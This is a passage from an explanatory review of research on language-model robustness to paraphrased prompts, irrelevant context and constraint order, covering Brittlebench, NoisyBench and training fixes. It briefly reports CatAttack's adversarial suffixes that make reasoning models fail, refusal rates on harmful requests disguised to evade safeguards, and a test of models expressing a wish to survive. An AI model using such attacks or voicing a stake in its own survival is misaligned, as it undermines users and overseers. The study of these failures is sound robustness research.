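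- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at both ends of the prompt
- augmentation, which adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrase, in which GPT-4o changes the vocabulary, changes the syntax, or rewrites freely

Romanou and colleagues report a loss of up to about 21% in average performance. (Tran quotes 12%, from an earlier version of the paper.) The 21% figure appears to come from Llama 3.1 8B, whose average on the six multiple-choice tests fell by half, from 43.5% to 21.9%, when quotation marks were put around the prompt, with no change to the wording of the questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The paper's detailed results include a larger drop for Qwen3 8B, which fell 27.3 points, from 76.7% to 49.4%, when the same quotation marks were put around a prompt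 that included worked examples.

A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight (downloadable) models in 63% of cases. These alterations could be small, since even one swap between neighbours counts. One such swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The three paraphrase operators had average correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 when the prompt contained no worked examples, equivalent to two or three swaps. Blank lines around the prompt disturbed the order much more, with a correlation of 0.63.

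For each group, Romanou and colleagues report the loss under its most damaging edit. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.38 percentage points under paraphrase but 6.49 under word-level noise. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.66 and 9.32, respectively. However, the word-level group has more chances to include a very damaging edit, because it has six edits and the paraphrase group has three. The table also gives the average loss across all edits in each group, calculated from the individual results.

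| Model | Word-level noise, worst edit | Word-level noise, average | Paraphrase, worst edit | Paraphrase, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 3.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 5.53 | 5.66 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 2.48 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 3.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Paraphrasing still does far less harm than noise for three of the four models, but the difference nearly disappears for GPT-5. Typos and missing function words lowered its score more than any paraphrase did, but all three paraphrases lowered it more than extra spaces or merged words did. GPT-5 also lost at least 3.5 points under every edit outside the padding group, even one that only put spaces around punctuation. Its loss under paraphrase may therefore come from a general weakness at that reasoning setting rather than from particular trouble with unfamiliar wording.

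The averages also cover only six benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's worst paraphrase loss was 0.7 to 12.4 points, which overlaps heavily with the interval for noise, 4.1 to 17.2. For Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0 to 1.5 for paraphrase and 4.2 to 10.1 for noise, so the difference between the two is much better supported. None of these figures are adjusted for the size of the edits. A later section makes that adjustment using token-matched paraphrases.

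Some of the worst results occur because the model copies broken words from the prompt into its answer. On HumanEval, word-level noise reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% in this way. A line containing "numbe r" won't run even if the logic is right. The user is left without working code, but the low score doesn't show that the model misunderstood the request.

Reasoning step by step before answering helped only slightly. Under three of the most damaging word-level edits, Opus 4.5 lost 2.38 points with step-by-step reasoning and 2.79 without it. The same edits also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as graded by GPT-5, which may explain the small benefit.

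### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model that scores 75% under every wording may fail the same questions each time or different ones under each wording. Romanou and colleagues distinguish these cases by splitting the variance of the results into two parts.

Let *Yᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly under variant *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *mᵢ* be the fraction of variants on which it gets question *i* right, and let *μ* be the average of all the results. The distance of any single result from the average is then

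*Yᵢⱼ* − *μ* = (*mᵢ* − *μ*) + (*Yᵢⱼ* − *mᵢ*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all questions and variants gives the total variance on the left. On the right, the product of the two brackets averages to zero, because the results for each question lie as far above that question's own mean as below it. This leaves the averages of the two squared brackets. Since results that are all 0 or 1 with mean *m* have variance *m*(1 − *m*), the total is

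Var(*Y*) = average of (*mᵢ* − *μ*)² + average of *mᵢ*(1 − *mᵢ*)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when the model answers the same question correctly under one variant and incorrectly under another. Romanou and colleagues divide the second term by the total to get the brittleness score, which is the share of the variance that comes from the prompt.

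Suppose a model correctly answers all four variants of one question and two of the four variants of another. Its mean accuracy is 1 on the first question and 0.5 on the second, for an overall mean of 0.75.

- Question term: (0.25² + 0.25²) / 2 = 0.0625
- Prompt term: (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.125
- Prompt share: 0.125 / (0.0625 + 0.125) = 2/3

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, but this calculation attributes every change within a question to the wording. Suppose the model was guessing on the second question and had a 50% chance of being right whatever the wording. With one run per variant, the most likely result is still 2 out of 4, which would give the same prompt share of two thirds even though the wording had no effect. With ten runs per variant, the tester would see about five correct answers under each wording and could attribute the variation to chance.

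Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so they describe their prompt share as an upper bound. They ran Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token each time, but a commercial service isn't fully repeatable even at that setting. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), rerunning the same model on the same prompt accounted for between 10% and 34% of the variance in outputs. Creative writing leaves more room for variation than an exam does, so reruns probably account for a smaller share on Brittlebench.

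The prompt share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures cover all four groups of changes. Paraphrases alone would probably give a much smaller share, because they barely changed most scores. The share also depends on how harsh the edits are, so it is useful for comparing models within Brittlebench but doesn't apply to other sets of edits.

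A model can have a high prompt share and still be reliable. If a model always gets 99 questions right and gets one more right on half its variants, it scores 99.5%, but its prompt share is about 50% because there is very little variance in total and half of it comes from rewording that one question. Something similar may explain why the share exceeded one half on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now know enough to do similarly well on it, so more of the remaining difference between them comes from sensitivity to form.

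### When a paraphrase raises the score

Paraphrases raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B by 1.8 to 3.2 points and that of Llama 3.1 70B by 1.9 to 2.4. Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations besides real robustness. GPT-4o may have replaced odd or awkward phrasing with more standard language, which any model can read more easily. Models may also do better on text that another model wrote. A third possibility, based on the pen-pal example, is that the paraphrase had already solved part of the problem.

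All three would make paraphrase look less harmful, so the small losses in the table may underestimate the harm when real users reword prompts. Tran likewise warns that free paraphrasing is a confounded test because it can improve accuracy. The gains also depended on the setting, since the same paraphrases lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 3.3 to 4.3 points when worked examples preceded the question.

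A benchmark's original wording can lower a model's score. Some multiple-choice tests take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model may lose a point because the correct option is worded unusually. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes ParaEval, which produces several wordings of each option and keeps the most probable one. This tests whether the model can identify the fact in at least one wording. Averaging over the wordings would test whether it can do so in all of them, which is closer to what users need.

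### Flips that cancel out

A model can get the same score under two wordings of a test even if its result on every question changes. On a two-question test, for example, it might get only question 1 right under the first wording and only question 2 right under the second, scoring 50% both times.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of rewording a prompt. Tran tested an operator that swaps commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", and found that accuracy barely changed on any model tested, even though around fifty answers changed on each. Faghih and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting two rates, one for correct answers that a paraphrase turned wrong and one for wrong answers that it turned right.

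Flip rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts all changes alike. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under one kind of perturbation, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen switching more often between two wrong answers. Qwen could also have lost less accuracy by correcting more of its wrong answers, so a study needs to report each type of flip to distinguish the two explanations.

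The number of paraphrases also affects the result. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested up to five per question and found that models gave more distinct answers as the number grew. Some increase is inevitable because each paraphrase is another chance for the answer to change. If each had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the chance of at least one change among five would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Faghih and colleagues report a rate of this kind, the share of questions on which any two versions receive different answers, so it isn't directly comparable with a flip rate from a single paraphrase.

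Sadrieh measured how much the best wording depends on the question. The first step is to find the score gap between the best and worst wording of each question and average it over all questions. The second is to find the gap between the wordings with the best and worst average scores on the whole dataset. The interaction fraction is 1 minus the ratio of the second gap to the first. In the two-question example, the first gap is 1 and the second is 0, so the fraction is 100% and no wording is better overall.

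Across eleven datasets and four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the interaction fraction averaged 54%. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, it was about 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. On some tests of inference and word meaning, it exceeded 70%. Searching for one good wording therefore helps on datasets like HellaSwag, but leaves most of the sensitivity in place on those inference and word-meaning tests.

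Rewording a query can also change which model answers it when a service uses a router to choose among several models. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) found in *When is Routing Meaningful?* that routers which match a query to similar past queries often sent reworded versions to a different model, particularly when the available models were specialists. Routers that used a language model to choose were much more stable.

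There is still little direct evidence on how rewording affects models released since mid-2026. The two commercial models in Brittlebench both date from 2025. *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a paper from October 2026, tested paraphrasing on 262 prompts about whether models put protecting one subject ahead of the wider consequences. Two judges had to approve every paraphrase, and each of four models answered each one four times. No model showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the subject first. The repeated runs make this check more careful than most, but it compares average rates, so changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out. The paper limits the result to its own style of rewrites.

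### Training the sensitivity away

The simplest remedy is to train the model on many wordings of each task. Researchers have tried several ways to improve on this, mostly with small models.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, train on rewordings that never exist as text. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the prompt as lists of numbers, known as hidden states. In Llama 2 13B, the drop in quality under the worst paraphrase tended to be larger when its hidden state was further from that of the original, with a modest rank correlation of 0.36. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, uses this pattern in two alternating loops:

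1. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and searches for the largest shift in the hidden states that barely changes the model's error in predicting a good reply. The limit on the error stands in for the rule that a paraphrase must keep the meaning.
2. The outer loop keeps the shift fixed and trains the model to produce the good reply anyway.

Fu and Barez tested their trained models on 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, using a grader to compare the replies with GPT-4's. On the worst wording of each request, Llama 3 8B won 1.44% of comparisons after ordinary training and 1.99% after training with their method. Mistral 7B went from 0.01% to 1.59%, and Llama 2 13B, tested on 40 requests, from 0.04% to 4.01%. On the best wordings, the models trained with their method won between 37% and 50%, so nearly all of the gap between best and worst wordings remained. On Llama 3 8B, a simpler method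 that trains the model to answer paraphrases alike did better on the worst wording, winning 3.09%. In a second experiment on the same model, Fu and Barez's method won 4.98%, and the difference between that and the earlier 1.99% is larger than the improvement they were measuring.

Agrawal and colleagues repair the prompt instead of changing the model that answers it. In self-denoising, the model receives the damaged instruction with a few examples of repairs, writes a clean version, and then follows it. It can repeat the repair up to five times, stopping when nothing changes. One pass of repair reduced the proportion of accuracy lost to damaged instructions by 41.7% on average, repeated passes by 44.3%, and repeated passes with a model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of repairs by 59.2%.

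The averages obscure how much less a single pass helped with synonyms than with typos. It cut the loss from character-level typos from 7.7% to 1.6%, but the loss from TextFooler's synonyms only from 17.4% to 13.0%. This is probably because a typo usually has one obvious correction, while a badly chosen synonym is a real word that gives no sign of what it replaced. A fluent paraphrase gives even less to correct, and Agrawal and colleagues leave it to future work. They tested two older models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5, on three classification tasks. A later section covers rewording incoming text as a defence against prompt injection.

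Sadrieh examined why training on many wordings works less well than it might. Each training step uses a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for each of the model's parameters. Different wordings of the same examples produced conflicting gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings gave opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

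The thesis adapts two methods for merging separately trained models, calling them Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest 20% of each wording's adjustments. For each parameter, it then checks whether the positive or negative adjustments have the larger total and averages only those with that sign. If three wordings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.33, but Prompt-TIES ignores the −1 and uses 2.5. Prompt-DARE discards adjustments at random instead of by size.

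Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on eleven others. On the two small models, both merging methods roughly halved the variation in score between wordings of the same question. This measure excluded questions that a model failed under every wording, because they would have counted as perfectly stable. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and suspects that the merging methods don't suit LoRA. Model size and training method changed together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

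Neither method reliably improved the worst template. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the best average accuracy on three of the four models. Even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates ranged from 34% of the average score on Llama 3.1 8B to 57% on Llama 3.2 1B.

Training for consistency also requires deciding what should stay the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, point out that two summaries can be nearly identical overall and still differ in a medical condition or a final conclusion. Their training method therefore splits each output into segments and penalises those whose meaning changes most, instead of comparing whole answers. They report more stable summaries when prompts are altered by typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases.

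Training can also make a wrong answer consistent. Sadrieh examined six questions about cause and effect on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong.

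## What does irrelevant material in the context do?

Irrelevant material in the context usually lowers a model's score, and the drop is larger when the material resembles the question. Studies differ widely on the size of the drop. In a benchmark from January 2026, every model lost at least 30% of its average score when closely related but useless text came with the question, and one small model lost 81%. In a more tightly controlled test from August 2026, no model lost more than about six percentage points. Part of the difference comes from how the testers made their distractors and averaged the scores.

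### How testers make distractors

Early tests added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, found that this sharply reduced accuracy. Taking the majority answer from several attempts and telling the model to ignore irrelevant information both helped. Two more mathematics benchmarks, GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic, followed in 2024. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists both among the tests that use distractors or controlled edits.

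Later tests add far more text, and they add it in more places.

| Distractor | How testers make it | What can spoil the test | Mill Lane example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | Write one and put it in the problem | It adds a condition | The company's 1,200 kilometres of pipe |
| Random documents | Draw them from a collection, whatever their topic | One happens to contain the answer | A hundred encyclopaedia passages |
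| Unrelated chat history | Take conversations from other users | An old request still seems open | An earlier exchange about a salad recipe |
| Hard negative | Search for a similar document, or have a model write one | It supports a different answer | The interruption on Mill Road |
| Surplus tools | Describe tools that the task doesn't need | One of them can do the job | A parcel tracker next to the tool that looks up water outages |

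The added text must not help the model either. Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" or "football". *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that putting a sentence about the main language of Russia before the prompt shifted the model's top answers to words like "Spanish". The sentence was about another country, but it showed that the answer should be the name of a language.

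In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench from 11 existing datasets that cover questions about retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (including social bias) and tool use. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four settings: alone, with 100 random passages, with a chat history of 20 unrelated conversations, and with a hard negative. In all but one of the datasets, most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, whereas those of 2023 were single sentences.

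The document datasets already included hard negatives. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long texts that were supposed to sound relevant without affecting the answer. Lee and colleagues used two more prompts to check whether each text was consistent with the question and whether it gave the answer away, and discarded 2.7% of the items. That low figure is not very reassuring, because the checking prompts describe a distractor as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. For example, they require the distractor to be a date if the answer is a date, which makes little sense for a long document.

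Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, checked their distractors more thoroughly. They started with 270 questions, each about one long document, and searched for real documents on the same topic. They discarded a candidate if a model could answer the question from its title and abstract. They also excluded near copies, defined as documents that shared at least 45% of their distinct tokens with the source. People then reviewed the filtered results and flagged 42 of 274 items (15%) for repair. The reviewers also looked for duplicates and for questions that general knowledge could answer, so not all 42 had leaked answers.

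### What NoisyBench found

Lee and colleagues tested seven models. The scores below are averages over the 11 datasets for four of them.

| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

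The last model is small and distilled, meaning that its developers trained it on the outputs of a larger model. The 81% loss is its drop from 32.4 to 6.3.

The averages are harmonic means, which exaggerate a collapse on a single dataset. The harmonic mean of *n* scores is *n* divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

*H* = *n* / (1/*x₁* + 1/*x₂* + … + 1/*xₙ*)

If a model scores 80 on one test and 2 on another, its ordinary mean is 41 but its harmonic mean is only 3.9. Something similar happened to the distilled model with hard negatives. Its score on a retail customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the reciprocal of that score makes up 72% of the sum of reciprocals. The losses are still large when measured by the ordinary mean, which fell 45% for the distilled model, from 48.5 to 26.8, and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80.2 to 57.0. Gemini's harmonic mean fell 38%.

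The losses also varied widely between tests. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.6 points on SealQA, a set of search questions, and 4.5 on competition mathematics, but 51 on MultihopRAG, whose questions require combining several documents, and almost 50 on the retail test. The retail result needs some caution. In that kind of test, a second model plays the customer, and a hard negative that Lee and colleagues show for the matching airline test reads like part of the customer's instructions. If they put the hard negatives in those instructions, the text may have confused the model playing the customer as well as the agent.

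Unrelated chat seems to cause a different problem, in which the model loses track of the user's current question. In one transcript, the model reasons as if a long mixture of old conversations were the user's latest message before it gets to the chemistry question. Lee and colleagues normally put distractors before the question. Scores fell further when they put the chat after it, because models tended to answer the last message.

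The bias test, called BBQ, includes questions that the text doesn't answer. In one, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they got their jobs, and the model must say which of them did well in high school. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ fell from 94.0 to 60.5, and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. Lee and colleagues cite these drops as evidence that even random text can cause misaligned behaviour, but their table shows that both occurred with hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. A different test, which measures whether a model expresses a wish to survive, supports their claim better. Unrelated chat lowered Gemini's score on that test from 84.4 to 53.7.

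The low BBQ scores probably reflect systematic errors rather than random ones. On most datasets, Lee and colleagues count a question as solved if any of several attempts (eight by default) is correct. With eight attempts, choosing at random among three options would score about 96%, since the chance of missing every time is (2/3)⁸, or 4%. If they used eight attempts on BBQ, the hard negatives must have pushed the models towards the same wrong answers repeatedly.

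Some of those answers may have been reasonable. One question names two parents who refused to sign a permission slip and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The hard negative contains stories about the same named people, and the model's reasoning cites a scene in which the woman accepts her husband's view. That scene is weak evidence, but it is relevant to the question, so the distractor may have changed the task. In a transcript of the same question without the stories, the model's reasoning mentions a statement in the instructions that each document argues for one option. If the same statement came with the hard negatives, the prompt encouraged the model to use them as evidence.

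Lee and colleagues also turned the models into agents by giving them tools such as a document search and a calculator. This raised scores on clean questions, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs and carry errors from one step into the next. This is plausible, but comparing scores doesn't isolate either cause.

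Distractors improved some results and worsened others. When Lee and colleagues added random documents to harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 49.0%, and the model did not become more likely to refuse harmless questions. On the same harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate fell from 82.3% to 75.9%.

### Do models mistake distractors for evidence?

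Lee and colleagues argue that models mistake distractors that resemble the question for useful information. They sorted distractors by how closely their embeddings matched the question, and found that greater similarity went with lower accuracy and more reasoning. They also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one, and found that a small Qwen model gave much more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits their account, but the extra attention may be a result of the confusion rather than its cause.

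If they are right, a distractor should do most harm when it offers a rival answer or method, and little harm when the question makes clear which text to use. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this on five open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the number of distractors separately from their similarity to the target problem:

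- In mathematics problems, a similar distractor had the same topic but needed a different operation. These lowered accuracy.
- In analogy problems, the model had to work out a hidden rule from examples, and a similar distractor followed another rule. These did the most harm.
- In chains of linked facts, a similar distractor used the same types of names. These did no harm, because the names in the question identified the right chain.

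*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found a similar tolerance in four-step deductions surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most of the open models it tested stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no mistakes with 128. However, DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64, even though it was trained to reason at length.

More direct evidence comes from *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), which describes a test with one target fact hidden in a passage from a novel, together with decoys that resemble it. The expected accuracy with *N* distractors is

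*A*(*N*) ≈ *a₀* + (1 − *a₀*)*qᴺ*

Here *a₀* is the accuracy that guessing would achieve, and *q* can be read as the chance that the model picks the right fact over any one distractor. Even if *q* is 0.99, when guessing never works the formula gives an accuracy of 61% with 50 distractors and 37% with 100. GPT-4o became less accurate as the number of distractors grew, and a manual check confirmed that its wrong answers were values from the distractors. The test had only ten trials per condition, so it supports the general pattern better than the exact formula.

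The account doesn't explain why random documents hurt. A passage about religion in Thailand contains no rival answer to a physics question, yet random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by 9% and the distilled model's by 64%. In one failure with random documents, the model never mentions them in the quoted reasoning and uses a stereotype to guess that the lawyer had done better at school than the bartender.

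Some other process must be at work in such cases. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) proposes one. It identifies particular attention heads (the units that carry out attention) whose focus on an unrelated sentence coincides with weaker support for the correct answer. Through these heads, irrelevant words could interfere with the answer even if the model never treats them as a reason for it.

Length alone is a less likely explanation. In *QMFOL* (2026), a set of logic problems, adding 20 distractor rules clearly reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, but adding 600 tokens of meaningless filler had very little effect. Lee and colleagues held the total length constant and found that mixing several kinds of distractor did more damage than using any single kind.

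### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Lee and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning improves accuracy by generating five answers to each question and sorting them by length. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they examined. On clean questions, longer answers were less accurate on the bias test and on a set of logic puzzles, but more accurate on the retail test and on Musique, another test that requires combining documents.

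Comparing answers to the same question is a good design because it controls for question difficulty. But the length of the reasoning wasn't fixed, and the model may have written more because it was already going wrong. To find out whether the extra reasoning itself causes errors, a tester would need to set the amount of reasoning and compare accuracy.

Distractor length had a slight negative correlation with answer length, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to having more to read. In *QMFOL*, distractors also turned some wrong answers into right ones, which the paper attributes to deeper thinking.

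*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found further signs that reasoning can build on a distraction. It tested models that read both images and text. Those with reasoning training generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from. The difference was consistent in wrong answers, where the reasoning-trained models often used those details as supporting evidence.

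### The sentence about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for short additions that would make reasoning models fail at mathematics. In their method, CatAttack, one model adds text before or after a problem and revises it up to 20 times, until a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, gets the answer wrong. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the altered problems also misled the stronger DeepSeek R1. People who checked these failures found that only 60% of the altered problems still posed the original question and that the model was wrong on about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent failures were genuine.

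Rajeev and colleagues picked three of the genuine additions that could go with any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. They tested these on 225 problems. DeepSeek R1's error rate was 1.7 times normal with the savings advice and twice normal with the suggested answer, but it did not rise with the cat sentence.

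That contradicts the paper's best-known claim, that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Even on a smaller model distilled from R1, the increase was only 24%. The cat sentence is also the only pure distractor of the three, since the savings advice is a kind of instruction and the third addition suggests a wrong answer.

Rajeev and colleagues also report that the error rate triples, from 1.5% to 4.5%, when a problem counts as failed if any of the three additions causes an error. This increase overstates the harm, because three additions, like several paraphrases of one question, give a model more chances to fail. Even if the additions had no effect, three independent tries at a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. That 4.4% would be lower in practice, because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems. The counts are also very small,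 since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four.

CatAttack also made responses longer. After one of the additions, 28.0% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its original response, and 16.2% were more than twice as long. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26.4% and 9.9%. Response length varies between runs of the same prompt, so some of this lengthening would happen without any addition. Still, a distractor may noticeably raise costs for anyone who pays by the token, even when the answer is right.

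### Tools an agent doesn't need

An agent reads a description of every tool it can call, so each one it doesn't need is a potential distractor. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) add unneeded tools at three levels of severity. The mildest adds three unrelated tools, the next adds five from the same or other categories, and the most severe adds eight whose names resemble the right tool's. Testers need to make sure that none of the added tools can do the job, because choosing one that could would not be a mistake.

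Chen and Yuille report results for the middle level on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. After ordinary training to imitate an expert's actions, the model chose correctly 57.1% of the time on the unchanged tasks and 49.2% with five surplus tools. Their method also shows the model a wrong action it would probably have taken, and trains it to prefer the expert's. This raised the scores to 90.9% and 84.5%.

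The better training made the agent much more accurate but only reduced the loss from surplus tools from 7.9 points to 6.4. That difference is doubtful, because results for the imitation-trained model varied a lot between training runs. It is also unclear whether the loss grows steadily or jumps when the names become similar, because there are no separate scores for three and eight tools.

### Newer models lose less, at least on documents

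NoisyBench's models date from 2025. Luo and colleagues tested some newer models in a way that separates the effect of similarity from that of length. Each question's random documents were hard negatives from other questions, so the random documents and hard negatives came from the same sources and had similar lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Source alone | 2 random | 2 hard negatives | 4 random | 4 hard negatives |
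|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding four hard negatives more than tripled the length of the typical context, yet the largest loss was 6.2 points. Only GPT-5-mini did clearly worse with hard negatives than with random documents (*p* = 0.016 when Luo and colleagues pooled both context sizes). Gemini 3.5 Flash barely changed. Each model answered each version only once, and the hard negatives were slightly longer than the random documents, so chance or the extra length could explain gaps of two or three points.

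In *QMFOL*, which added up to 20 distractor rules, the larger, newer models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also lost less accuracy than most of the other models.

Differences between the tests may explain some of this result, so it doesn't show that irrelevant material is no longer a problem for models. In MUDDLE, the answer was always somewhere in the context, and the prompt told the model to use only the documents and to reply "Not answerable" if they didn't contain it. Many NoisyBench questions come with no document that answers them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many of the hard negatives to make the question harder. Running the newer models on NoisyBench would show how much of the difference is due to the models. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

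### Training a model to find the useful source

Lee and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen3-4B. These are its average scores with hard negatives.

| Remedy | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| A prompt designed for searching long contexts | 25.0 |
| Training on example answers | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers | 31.5 |
| The same, with an added reward for finding the useful source | 33.4 |

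In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the model learns to ignore distractors, because it can be right by luck or from memory. RARE (rationale-aware reward) therefore adds a reward when the model copies or paraphrases helpful text into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model judges whether it picked the right text. The training questions come with a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither. During training, the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell.

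The ordinary reward added 6.9 points, and RARE added another 1.9. RARE raised the score on seven of the 11 datasets and lowered it on four. The starting point is also uncertain, because Lee and colleagues report 32.7 for an untreated Qwen3-4B with hard negatives in the main benchmark and don't explain why it is 24.6 here. Compared with the higher figure, the fully trained model hardly improved.

With random documents, the individual scores average about 45 with RARE, compared with 38.1 for the ordinary reward and 35.7 for no treatment. Most of the gain over the ordinary reward comes from one set of logic puzzles, where the score more than doubled. Without that jump, the average would be about 39. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained less from the full treatment, rising from 41.6 to 44.4 with hard negatives.

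Other studies cast doubt on the finding that training on example answers makes matters worse. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, report that training on mathematics problems with strong distractors improved performance, even on kinds of problems that the training didn't cover. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, states that irrelevant documents had lowered the model's score on factual questions by 30% to 40%, and that training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the loss to 10%. Lee and colleagues attribute their poor result to forgetting, meaning that the new training damaged skills the model already had. The problem may therefore be how they trained on the examples rather than the use of examples itself.

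Changing a model's hidden states while it processes a prompt has had little effect so far. Gupta and colleagues shifted these states towards patterns associated with cleaner prompts, which raised the average score on two sets of questions about long documents by 0.42 points out of 100.

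## Does the order of constraints matter?

Reordering independent constraints doesn't change which answers are acceptable, but it can change how many of the constraints a model meets. In a 2025 study of models that are now at least two years old, putting the hardest constraints first raised one model's score by almost eight percentage points. Studies from 2026 mostly find small average effects, although individual answers still change.

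### When a new order keeps the task the same

Constraints are independent when a checker can test a finished answer against each one without looking at the others. An acceptable answer passes every check, and the order of the checks makes no difference. The three constraints in the Mill Lane request are independent. The table compares this case with four in which reordering the constraints changes the task.

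| Kind of constraint | Original order | New order | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Answer in one sentence. Use the 24-hour clock. | Use the 24-hour clock. Answer in one sentence. | Nothing |
| Steps | Delete the notice's last sentence. Then add "Call us for help" at the end. | Add "Call us for help" at the end of the notice. Then delete the last sentence. | The new sentence disappears and the one about bottled water stays |
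| Exception | Write numbers as words. Make an exception for the date. Don't abbreviate. | Write numbers as words. Don't abbreviate. Make an exception for the date. | The exception now seems to cover abbreviations, so "14 Apr" is acceptable |
| Reference | Name the day. Put the above in bold. Give the hours. | Name the day. Give the hours. Put the above in bold. | The hours must be in bold too |
| Later instruction wins | Use the 12-hour clock. Use the 24-hour clock. | Use the 24-hour clock. Use the 12-hour clock. | "09:00" becomes "9 am" |

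The last case is common in conversations, where people usually expect a new instruction to replace an earlier one that contradicts it. Without that convention, no answer satisfies both clock rules, whichever comes first.

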